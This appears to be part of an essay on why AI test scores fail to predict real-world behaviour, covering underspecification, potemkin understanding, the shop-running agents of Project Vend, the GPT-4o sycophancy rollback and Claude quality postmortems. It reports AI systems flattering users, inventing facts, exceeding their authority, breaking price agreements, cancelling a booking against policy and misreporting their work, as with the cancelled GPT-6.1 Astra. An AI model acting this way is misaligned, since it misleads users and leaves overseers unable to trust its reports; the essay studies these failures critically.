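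Premise 3 becomes safer as the average rises. If 99.9% of turns are good, at least 98% of conversations must be free of errors, however the errors are distributed. But the average still counts every bad turn equally, whether the mistake is a clumsy greeting or a wrong dose of medicine.

Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* cites a complaint by Mitchell and colleagues that aggregate metrics hide where systems tend to succeed or fail. It adds that outsiders often can't find out for themselves because developers don't release the individual results.

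### Equal scores, different models

Even two models from the same training procedure can have the same average score but make different errors. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The score doesn't distinguish these models, so which one the procedure returns depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

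They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of

β − 1/D

where β is how fast the disease passes between people and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal only this difference. Suppose one forecaster assumes that β is 0.3 and D is 10, while another assumes 0.7 and 2. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well. But by the model's equations, the first forecaster should expect a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of less than 5%.

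D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image recogniser, changing only the random numbers. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on heavily distorted versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy of the 50 copies | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
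| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on distorted ones. A larger model trained on far more images was more accurate throughout, but its copies also varied much more on some distortions than on ordinary photographs.

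The copies differed on the ordinary photographs as well as the distorted ones, so their differences can't be dismissed as the result of an unfair test, or treated only as a problem for Premise 4, which concerns the match between tests and use. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their almost equal accuracy. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed about half of the time.

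The same study has an example closer to ignoring plain context. In it, 100 versions of a language model learned to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and all of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The test sentences contained enough information to identify the person, but the models could also guess from stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some versions therefore relied on the stereotype much more than others, but their accuracy scores didn't show which ones.

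### Defining a concept and then misusing it

An exam has the same weakness if students can pass it in ways the examiner didn't anticipate. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

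They call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f be one way of interpreting a concept, so that f(x) records whether an example x counts as correct under it, and let f* be the right interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must have understood the concept, but a language model might pass while misunderstanding it in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

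Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They misclassified about 28% of examples, and failed 40% of the time at both writing and editing examples. The published figure for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

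GPT-4o once correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it agreed that the word didn't rhyme.

The study doesn't report how people would do on the same tasks, which is a serious gap. Plenty of students can recite a definition but not apply it, so reciting one may be a poor test of understanding even for humans. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring several correct classifications before counting a model as having passed, and the model's later answers improved only modestly. Experts could also reasonably disagree about which biases appear in some of the psychology examples, which included 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

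A second experiment avoids most of these problems by checking each model against its own answers. The researchers asked each model to write either an example of a concept or something that wasn't an example, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o was inconsistent 32% of the time. The figure was less than 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

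Reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. In another test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and then graded its own answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong by its own standard about 33% of the time, against 23% for GPT-4o. All these models are old, and current ones may do much better, but the experiments still show why a correct explanation is weak evidence that the next step will be correct.

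### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Asking a model the same question many times can help to show what kind of mistake it makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, did this at least 30 times per question in most of their tests. They split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's error incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

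For example, a programming task might have a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Model A fails all 30 attempts, so its error is 1, and all of it is bias. Model B fails three of the 30, so its average score is 0.9 and its error is 0.1. Its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so its error incoherence is 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate.

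The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It rates a broken model that gives the same output to every question as perfectly coherent, and an excellent model whose few errors are random as highly incoherent. The same problem arises with models A and B above, where the better model gets the worse-sounding label. The critique also argues that the results on model size are mixed at best, and that nobody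 can extrapolate from them to machines far more capable than people.

One of the researchers accepted part of this in reply and suggested a more exact name, "cross-sample error-consistency". In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues clarified that they were measuring the make-up of the errors, not their number. They still consider the link with longer reasoning their most robust finding. Another possible explanation for the link is that some questions allow a plausible long argument for several answers but a plausible short argument for only one, in which case the link would come from the questions.

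Error incoherence is also different from stupid behaviour as defined above. A chatbot that contradicts itself in the same way every time has no variance, and a model that guesses at a question beyond its ability has a lot. The measure is more useful for telling a random slip from a fixed tendency, which the average score can't do. Variance is also simple to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from one model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. They note that this is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo its actions.

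### Claude runs a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, provided the physical labour. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit.

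Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius did several things well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when somebody asked for a brand of chocolate milk. It took up a suggestion to sell specialised items by advance order, and it refused requests for harmful goods.

It also lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge that held the same cola for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold them at a loss. Looking up a price is surely easier than tracking down Dutch chocolate milk, so this mistake fits the fourth sign.

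The discounts are harder to classify. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it relied on notes. It may have contradicted itself, or it may no longer have had the plan in front of it. In the second case the model lacked information, and the stupidity belongs to the whole system, which is all a customer sees. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to please. If so, some of the discounts were a competent pursuit of an unwanted goal.

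The strangest episode began on March 31, when Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. It then said it had signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods, although its instructions described it as a digital agent. Anthropic doesn't know why the episode began or ended.

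### Newer models and larger shops

The business then improved a lot. According to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the shop moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, expanded to New York and London, and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Better tools helped, including a display of what each item had cost, as did a rule that Claudius must research the price and delivery time before answering a customer.

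Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager named Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, so the shop was giving away money in ways that the drop in discounts didn't show. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

Claudius kept making foolish decisions even as its results improved. When an employee reported shoplifting, it proposed to message the thieves, whom nobody had identified. It then tried to hire the employee as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It also agreed to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which an American law from 1958 forbids. Not knowing about that law is ordinary ignorance, and most human shopkeepers would probably have made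 the same mistake.

Customers could still break the system if they wanted to. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked a version of the vending machine into giving away all its stock.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full-size shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that an agent called Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. Another agent, Mona, ran a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested using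 an oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode in it.

That August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision seems defensible, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed it and carried it out. But Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Claudius had the same problem with its discount plan, and more than a year of better models had not fixed it.

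Newer models do well in simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Its rival GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the other sellers and soon sold below it. Undercutting rivals who have just agreed to keep their prices up can be good business, though dishonest, even if it looks self-contradictory.

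In the latest test, which used real money, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. Andon Labs published the results on December 5, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. Astra had the best average result, a loss of $89 per business, but sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists a seller of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503, and a business called Exhibit Volume that made none and lost $18. The best way for a model to protect its average was to do very little. However, 77 hours is too short a time to judge a new company, and many sensible human founders would also have been losing money by then.

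These stories can't show how common stupid decisions are, because Andon Labs and journalists naturally pass on the funniest mistakes, and nobody has published how many ordinary decisions the agents got right. There was also no human shopkeeper for comparison, and many customers in the first shop were trying to cause trouble. But the stories do show that an agent can go from losing money to making it and still try to hire a guard it has no authority to hire.

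### Whether "stupid" only means "unlike a human"

Someone could object that calling these systems stupid reveals more about people than about machines. People expect certain abilities to go together, and they call a system stupid when its abilities come in a different combination. A calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't recognise a face. A language model receives text in chunks, so counting the letters in a word may be harder for it than writing an essay about the word. People don't usually call a human stupid for understanding a novel but forgetting the exact wording of its first page, though that combination might seem very odd by a machine's standards. Mancoridis and colleagues even define a potemkin by comparison with the mistakes that humans make.

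The objection is right about the word "easier" in the fourth sign, because how easy a task is depends on who is doing it. But we can judge what is easy by the system's own record instead of by human ability. If a model copies numbers correctly 999 times in 1,000 and then miscopies the answer to a problem it has just solved, it has failed at something that is easy for it. GPT-4o's rhyme still counts as stupid, because the model itself rejected the word. The image recognisers' trouble with pixelated photographs doesn't count, because all 50 copies were bad at them and so lacked a skill that people happen to have.

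The other signs depend much less on human expectations. If an assistant says that a shop closes at five and later says that it closes at six, at least one of the statements is false. Repeating a failed action wastes time and money for any kind of agent. Deciding what counts as plain context is partly a human judgement, but an evaluator can check whether the system had the information by asking for it. If the assistant can answer that the user is allergic to nuts, recommending almond cake is a mistake even when judged only by information it already had.

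Human expectations still matter in practice, because people use them to decide what to check. A student who reads a perfect definition of a sonnet will probably trust the example underneath it. The student is therefore more likely to miss an error that no human teacher would make than an ordinary one, even if it is no worse in itself.

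## Products that passed their tests and disappointed in use

Developers also have to choose what to check before they release a product, and premise 4 is that their test conditions represent conditions of use. Outsiders can rarely check whether this is true, because companies publish little about their internal tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained how products that passed their checks went on to annoy or mislead users. Companies seldom explain releases that went well in this way, so these cases can't show how often products that pass their tests also work well in use.

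### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. An update that reached all users on April 25 made it noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

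OpenAI prepares an update by testing many small changes to the training separately and then combining them in one model. In the last stage of training, it scores the model's responses with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward for thumbs-up ratings from users and a penalty for thumbs-down. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

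Some invented numbers show how two changes can pass separately and fail together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal has 20% of the total weight, the honest reply still wins:

honest reply = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering reply = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Now suppose another change also rewards flattery and takes a further 20% of the weight. The honest reply then scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training begins to favour flattery. This happens once the new signals together have more than a third of the weight, and neither has that much alone.

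OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed the changes one at a time. It had seen memory make the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on them in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier that week, describes learning from such ratings as part of the company's usual method.

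### OpenAI's checks before the launch

OpenAI put the combined model through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reports about the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the intended behaviour well talk to the model at length | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly raised flattery |
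| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No launch test tracked flattery |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the model, and OpenAI compares ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The update had good test results, but some testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well. After two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

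The offline evaluations are the clearest example of Premise 4 failing. OpenAI treats them as a proxy for how useful a model will be, and it later said they had not been broad or deep enough to catch flattery. It also admitted that it had not focused on the growing number of people who asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where a chatbot that agrees with everything probably does the most harm.

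The A/B test was much closer to real use, because real people talked to the complete system about whatever they liked. The test conditions were hard to fault, except perhaps for the small number of users. The main problem was the feedback it relied on. Someone who has just been told that a rash plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, and any regret will come later. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In that respect the A/B test failed because of Premise 1, since immediate approval was a poor measure of what people wanted from the chatbot.

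The A/B test was also not fully independent of training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used such ratings to judge it. Approval was likely to rise in the trial whether or not the model had improved, as with the over-optimised rewards described earlier. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but an agreeable chatbot could easily do well on those.

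Average ratings may have hidden the worst conversations. If flattery makes 999 chats in a thousand slightly more pleasant and encourages somebody to do something dangerous in the other one, the average rating goes up. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had such a conversation, that would be half a million people.

This case is only analogous to a failure of premise 2, because the separate changes were parts of one training process, whereas the components discussed earlier pass their outputs to one another. Still, good results for each change did not guarantee that the changes would work well together. OpenAI tested the combination, but this didn't help because it had no test for flattery.

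Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to the experts, though this is easier to see in hindsight, because some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Their unease in April was a strong warning only if such doubts were rare, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

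### Behaviour as a reason to stop a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its review, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before launch. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was human judgement. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress, not to block launches directly.

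In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what the user had authorised and for telling the user what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of these two things, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

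Inaccurate reporting by an agent matters for evaluation as well as safety. A person who gives an agent a long task may read only its final summary. If the summary is inaccurate, the person may approve of work that was never done or that went beyond the request. Thumbs-up ratings would then be even less reliable than they were for GPT-4o.

The reports don't establish that the cancelled release resulted from the 2025 promise. The products also differed. GPT-6.1 Astra could carry out tasks on a computer, so exceeding its permission was a more direct danger than flattery. IANS also notes that OpenAI had paused development of highly capable models to examine its safeguards, which was a separate decision.

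Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was right to cancel the model, because nobody knows how it would have behaved with millions of users. But OpenAI evidently had a test for the problem and acted on the result, which it had not done with GPT-4o. For the stage when OpenAI's own staff use a model, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists close monitoring and alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

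### Three faults in the machinery behind Claude

A product can also get worse when nobody has retrained the model. In early August 2025, some users of Claude began to complain about the quality of its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to faults in the software and servers that run the models.

One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 5 it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made these errors much more common, and in the worst hour of August 31 the share reached 16%.

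Another fault, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. An English answer might include a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious mistake.

The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. Claude picks each word at random from a group that holds nearly all the probability, as in the nucleus sampling described earlier. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the most probable word sometimes disappeared from this group because parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same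 message could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model can make a mistake halfway through a test question and still reach the right answer, but a user reading along sees the mistake.

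Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a normal request succeeds 80% of the time and a misrouted one 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. In a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the result by more than a point. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 3.2 points, which a careful team should notice, but only if its test questions go through the same faulty routing as users' requests.

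The fault also affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during the period. The system tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people received one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. Three faults affected different models at different times, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read.

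Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. This addresses Premise 4, because the tests then use the same servers and routing that customers use. It added a pre-release check for the stray Thai and Chinese characters.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained again the following spring. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints on April 14 in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed the problems to three changes to Claude Code and related products. Willison (2026) points out that the models were not at fault. Customers who called the models directly from their own software were unaffected, so a benchmark run that way would not have detected the problems.

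On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the higher setting, some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, and Anthropic thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Many users disagreed. They could have raised the setting themselves, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

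This case is unusual because the tests seem to have been right. They measured a small loss in quality and a large gain in speed, but they couldn't measure how much that speed was worth to users. A user might happily wait another minute for a better answer when fixing a difficult bug, but wouldn't when renaming a file.

On March 26, Anthropic made another change to save time. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the system was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. This looks like stupid behaviour in the sense of the previous section, but the model was no longer receiving the information it needed.

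The faulty change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It caused trouble only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later asked two of its models to review the code that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

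The last change added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so on April 16 Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between actions and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It had already noticed that writing more made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

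LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently making the product worse for seven weeks. That is a little unfair, since a notice in the product did tell users about the lower reasoning effort. Anthropic's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models also needs some qualification. It did not change the models, but it knowingly made the default results slightly worse to make them faster.

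Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions. Changes that might reduce quality would reach users gradually, after a waiting period.

### Offline scores and business results at Booking.com

The same problem occurs outside chatbots. The travel website Booking.com tests its models in randomised trials, which give the new version to randomly chosen customers. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) report in *Learning to Match* that the company had validated hundreds of models this way. These trials measure how a change affects customers, so the company can compare that effect with the model's score on stored data.

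A year later, Bernardi and colleagues analysed about 150 successful applications from dozens of teams at Booking.com. Hundreds of millions of people had encountered them, according to MLOps Community's *Learning from 150 Successful ML-enabled Products at Booking.com*. Machine Learning at Scale's *#10 150 Successful Machine Learning Models* reports as a main lesson that a model's performance had no strong correlation with its business results. Hacklines' *Paper Summary* lists the lesson as "offline model performance is just a health check". Offline tests can reveal that a model is broken, but they can't predict how much customers will gain from one that works.

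A better score can fail to help customers. Suppose a hotel recommender's offline test measures how well the model predicts clicks. A new version might score higher by showing more luxury hotels with rooftop pools, which people click on but don't book. Or the old version may already place the hotel a customer wants among the first three results 95% of the time. Raising this to 97% improves the score, but most customers would have found their hotel anyway. A more accurate model may also be slower, and some customers will leave before the page loads. The offline score doesn't measure this delay, which was important enough at Booking.com to be a separate lesson in the study.

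Offline tests can still be useful despite the weak correlation. If a team runs trials only on models that have already done well offline, the worst models never reach customers, and the remaining differences in score may be too small to matter. Similarly, height helps a great deal in becoming a professional basketball player, but it is a poor guide to which professional will score the most points. The study covered successful applications, so its result probably applies more to choosing between decent models than to telling a decent model from a terrible one.

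Business results are also a proxy for what customers want. A website could sell more rooms by making people afraid of missing out, and a randomised trial would record this as an improvement. Random assignment can show that the change caused the extra sales, but someone still has to decide whether those sales are good for the customers.

### What a better test could have caught

A better test would have caught some of these failures, but others depended on how the product ran after release or on what people wanted from it.

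| Failure | Could a test have caught it before release? |
|---|---|
| Word limit in Claude Code | Yes. A broader set of evaluations showed the drop |
| Thai and Chinese characters in English answers | Probably, with a simple check on the servers that had the fault |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Probably, with a test written for it |
| Lost reasoning after an idle hour | Yes, but somebody had to think of leaving a session idle and then continuing for several turns |
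| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Only in part, because a later change to the live system made the fault much worse |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | The tests did measure the loss, but only users could say how much they minded |
| Better offline scores without better business results at Booking.com | No. Measuring the effect on customers requires customers |

The flattery was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process. The idle session was harder to catch in testing, because a tester could try thousands of equally ordinary situations without reaching that one. After a failure, the missing test always looks obvious. Adding a test for each past failure will catch the same fault next time, but the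 next product may fail in a way that no test covers.

Releasing a product does not automatically reveal its faults, either. Real users tried GPT-4o in the A/B test, and their reactions helped persuade OpenAI to launch it. Claude's users noticed a decline in early August 2025, but Anthropic began investigating only late that month, because the first complaints looked like the ones it always receives.

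## How to evaluate the whole system

Teams have four main ways to test an assembled system, and each misses failures that another would catch.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks with simulated users | Failed tasks, lost information, and errors that build up over many turns | Requests and reactions that the simulated user never produces |
| Conversations with people | Contradictions, ignored messages, an irritating manner | Rare faults, and false statements that the person can't check |
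| Expert review of finished work | Work that passes automatic tests but that nobody could use | Faults that show only after long use, or in files the expert doesn't open |
| Monitoring after release | Server faults, unexpected uses, rare events | Users who are misled, or who leave without complaining |

### Tasks with simulated users

Simulating the user makes whole tasks cheap to test. In tau2-bench, a public benchmark for customer service agents, one language model plays an airline passenger or a shopper. Another plays the agent, which must follow a written policy and can change the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the records with the correct ones. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 of these conversations with two older OpenAI models as agents. Generating and judging them cost about $88, or roughly four cents each.

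Comparing records is a good test because an agent can't pass it by sounding helpful. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow them to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway. The chat ended pleasantly, but the agent failed because the reservation should still have been in the records. When Im added no safeguards, agents made a change where they should have made none in 11.1% of conversations.

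But the final records don't show how the agent reached them. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the agents' changes broke the policy even though the final records were correct. For example, an agent might skip checking whether a passenger qualifies for a refund, and the records will still be correct if the passenger does qualify. The test can also be too strict. Two people read 120 of Im's conversations, and their verdicts imply that in about 11% of all the conversations, the agent handled the request correctly but failed the test.

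Simulated users that resemble the training data are also easier to satisfy than real ones, which may be why Takanobu's best booking assistant did so much worse with people.

### Rating each reply or the whole conversation

When people judge chatbots, the method affects which differences they notice. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared several methods using versions of the first BlenderBot. Crowdworkers played an assigned role and exchanged six messages each with a bot. Some rated every reply and then scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Others picked the better of two bots' replies at every turn. Others read two finished conversations and chose the bot they would rather talk to.

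Smith and colleagues expected one bot to beat three others: one that wrote shorter replies, one that was a much smaller model, and one that had no special training in dialogue. The table shows how often the expected winner won on the question of which bot people preferred. A figure near 50% means the method found no difference between the two bots.

| Rival bot | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation |
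|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The bot without dialogue training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. This was probably obvious to people who were in the middle of a conversation and saw a better reply beside the bad one, and less obvious to people reading a transcript. The difference in length also stood out more when people saw both bots. The effect of model size was subtle, and people seemed to detect it slightly better when they judged whole conversations.

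In these results, a method counts as sensitive if it favours the bot that the researchers expected to win. That is reasonable when one bot has no dialogue training, but longer replies aren't necessarily better, and a method that makes length easy to see may just reward length. Three pairs of bots are also too few to establish a general rule.

Ratings of whole conversations also depended more on the later replies, so a bot that starts badly and recovers may score higher than one that starts well and gets worse. These ratings varied more, too, when Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment. Single-bot ratings of both kinds depended heavily on the day, probably because different crowdworkers were available. If a team rates the old version of its bot in March and the new one in April, the difference in scores may therefore come from a change in raters.

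Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, asked narrower questions. They collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each between students and four chatbots, and paid experienced annotators to judge them. Besides the usual ratings and comparisons, the annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contradicted something the bot had said earlier or ignored what the user had just said.

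Annotators agreed with each other more on most of these questions than on ratings or comparisons. The questions were also often more sensitive to differences between bots. With 32 conversations per bot, the question about self-contradiction showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six pairs of bots. Ratings of consistency did so in two pairs, whether annotators rated each reply or the whole conversation, and direct comparisons did so in one.

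The yes-or-no answers were also better than the annotators' ratings at predicting how the students had rated their own conversations. Contradictions, irrelevant replies and failures of common sense were strongly related to low ratings, but a bot's use of factual knowledge was a poor predictor of how students rated it.

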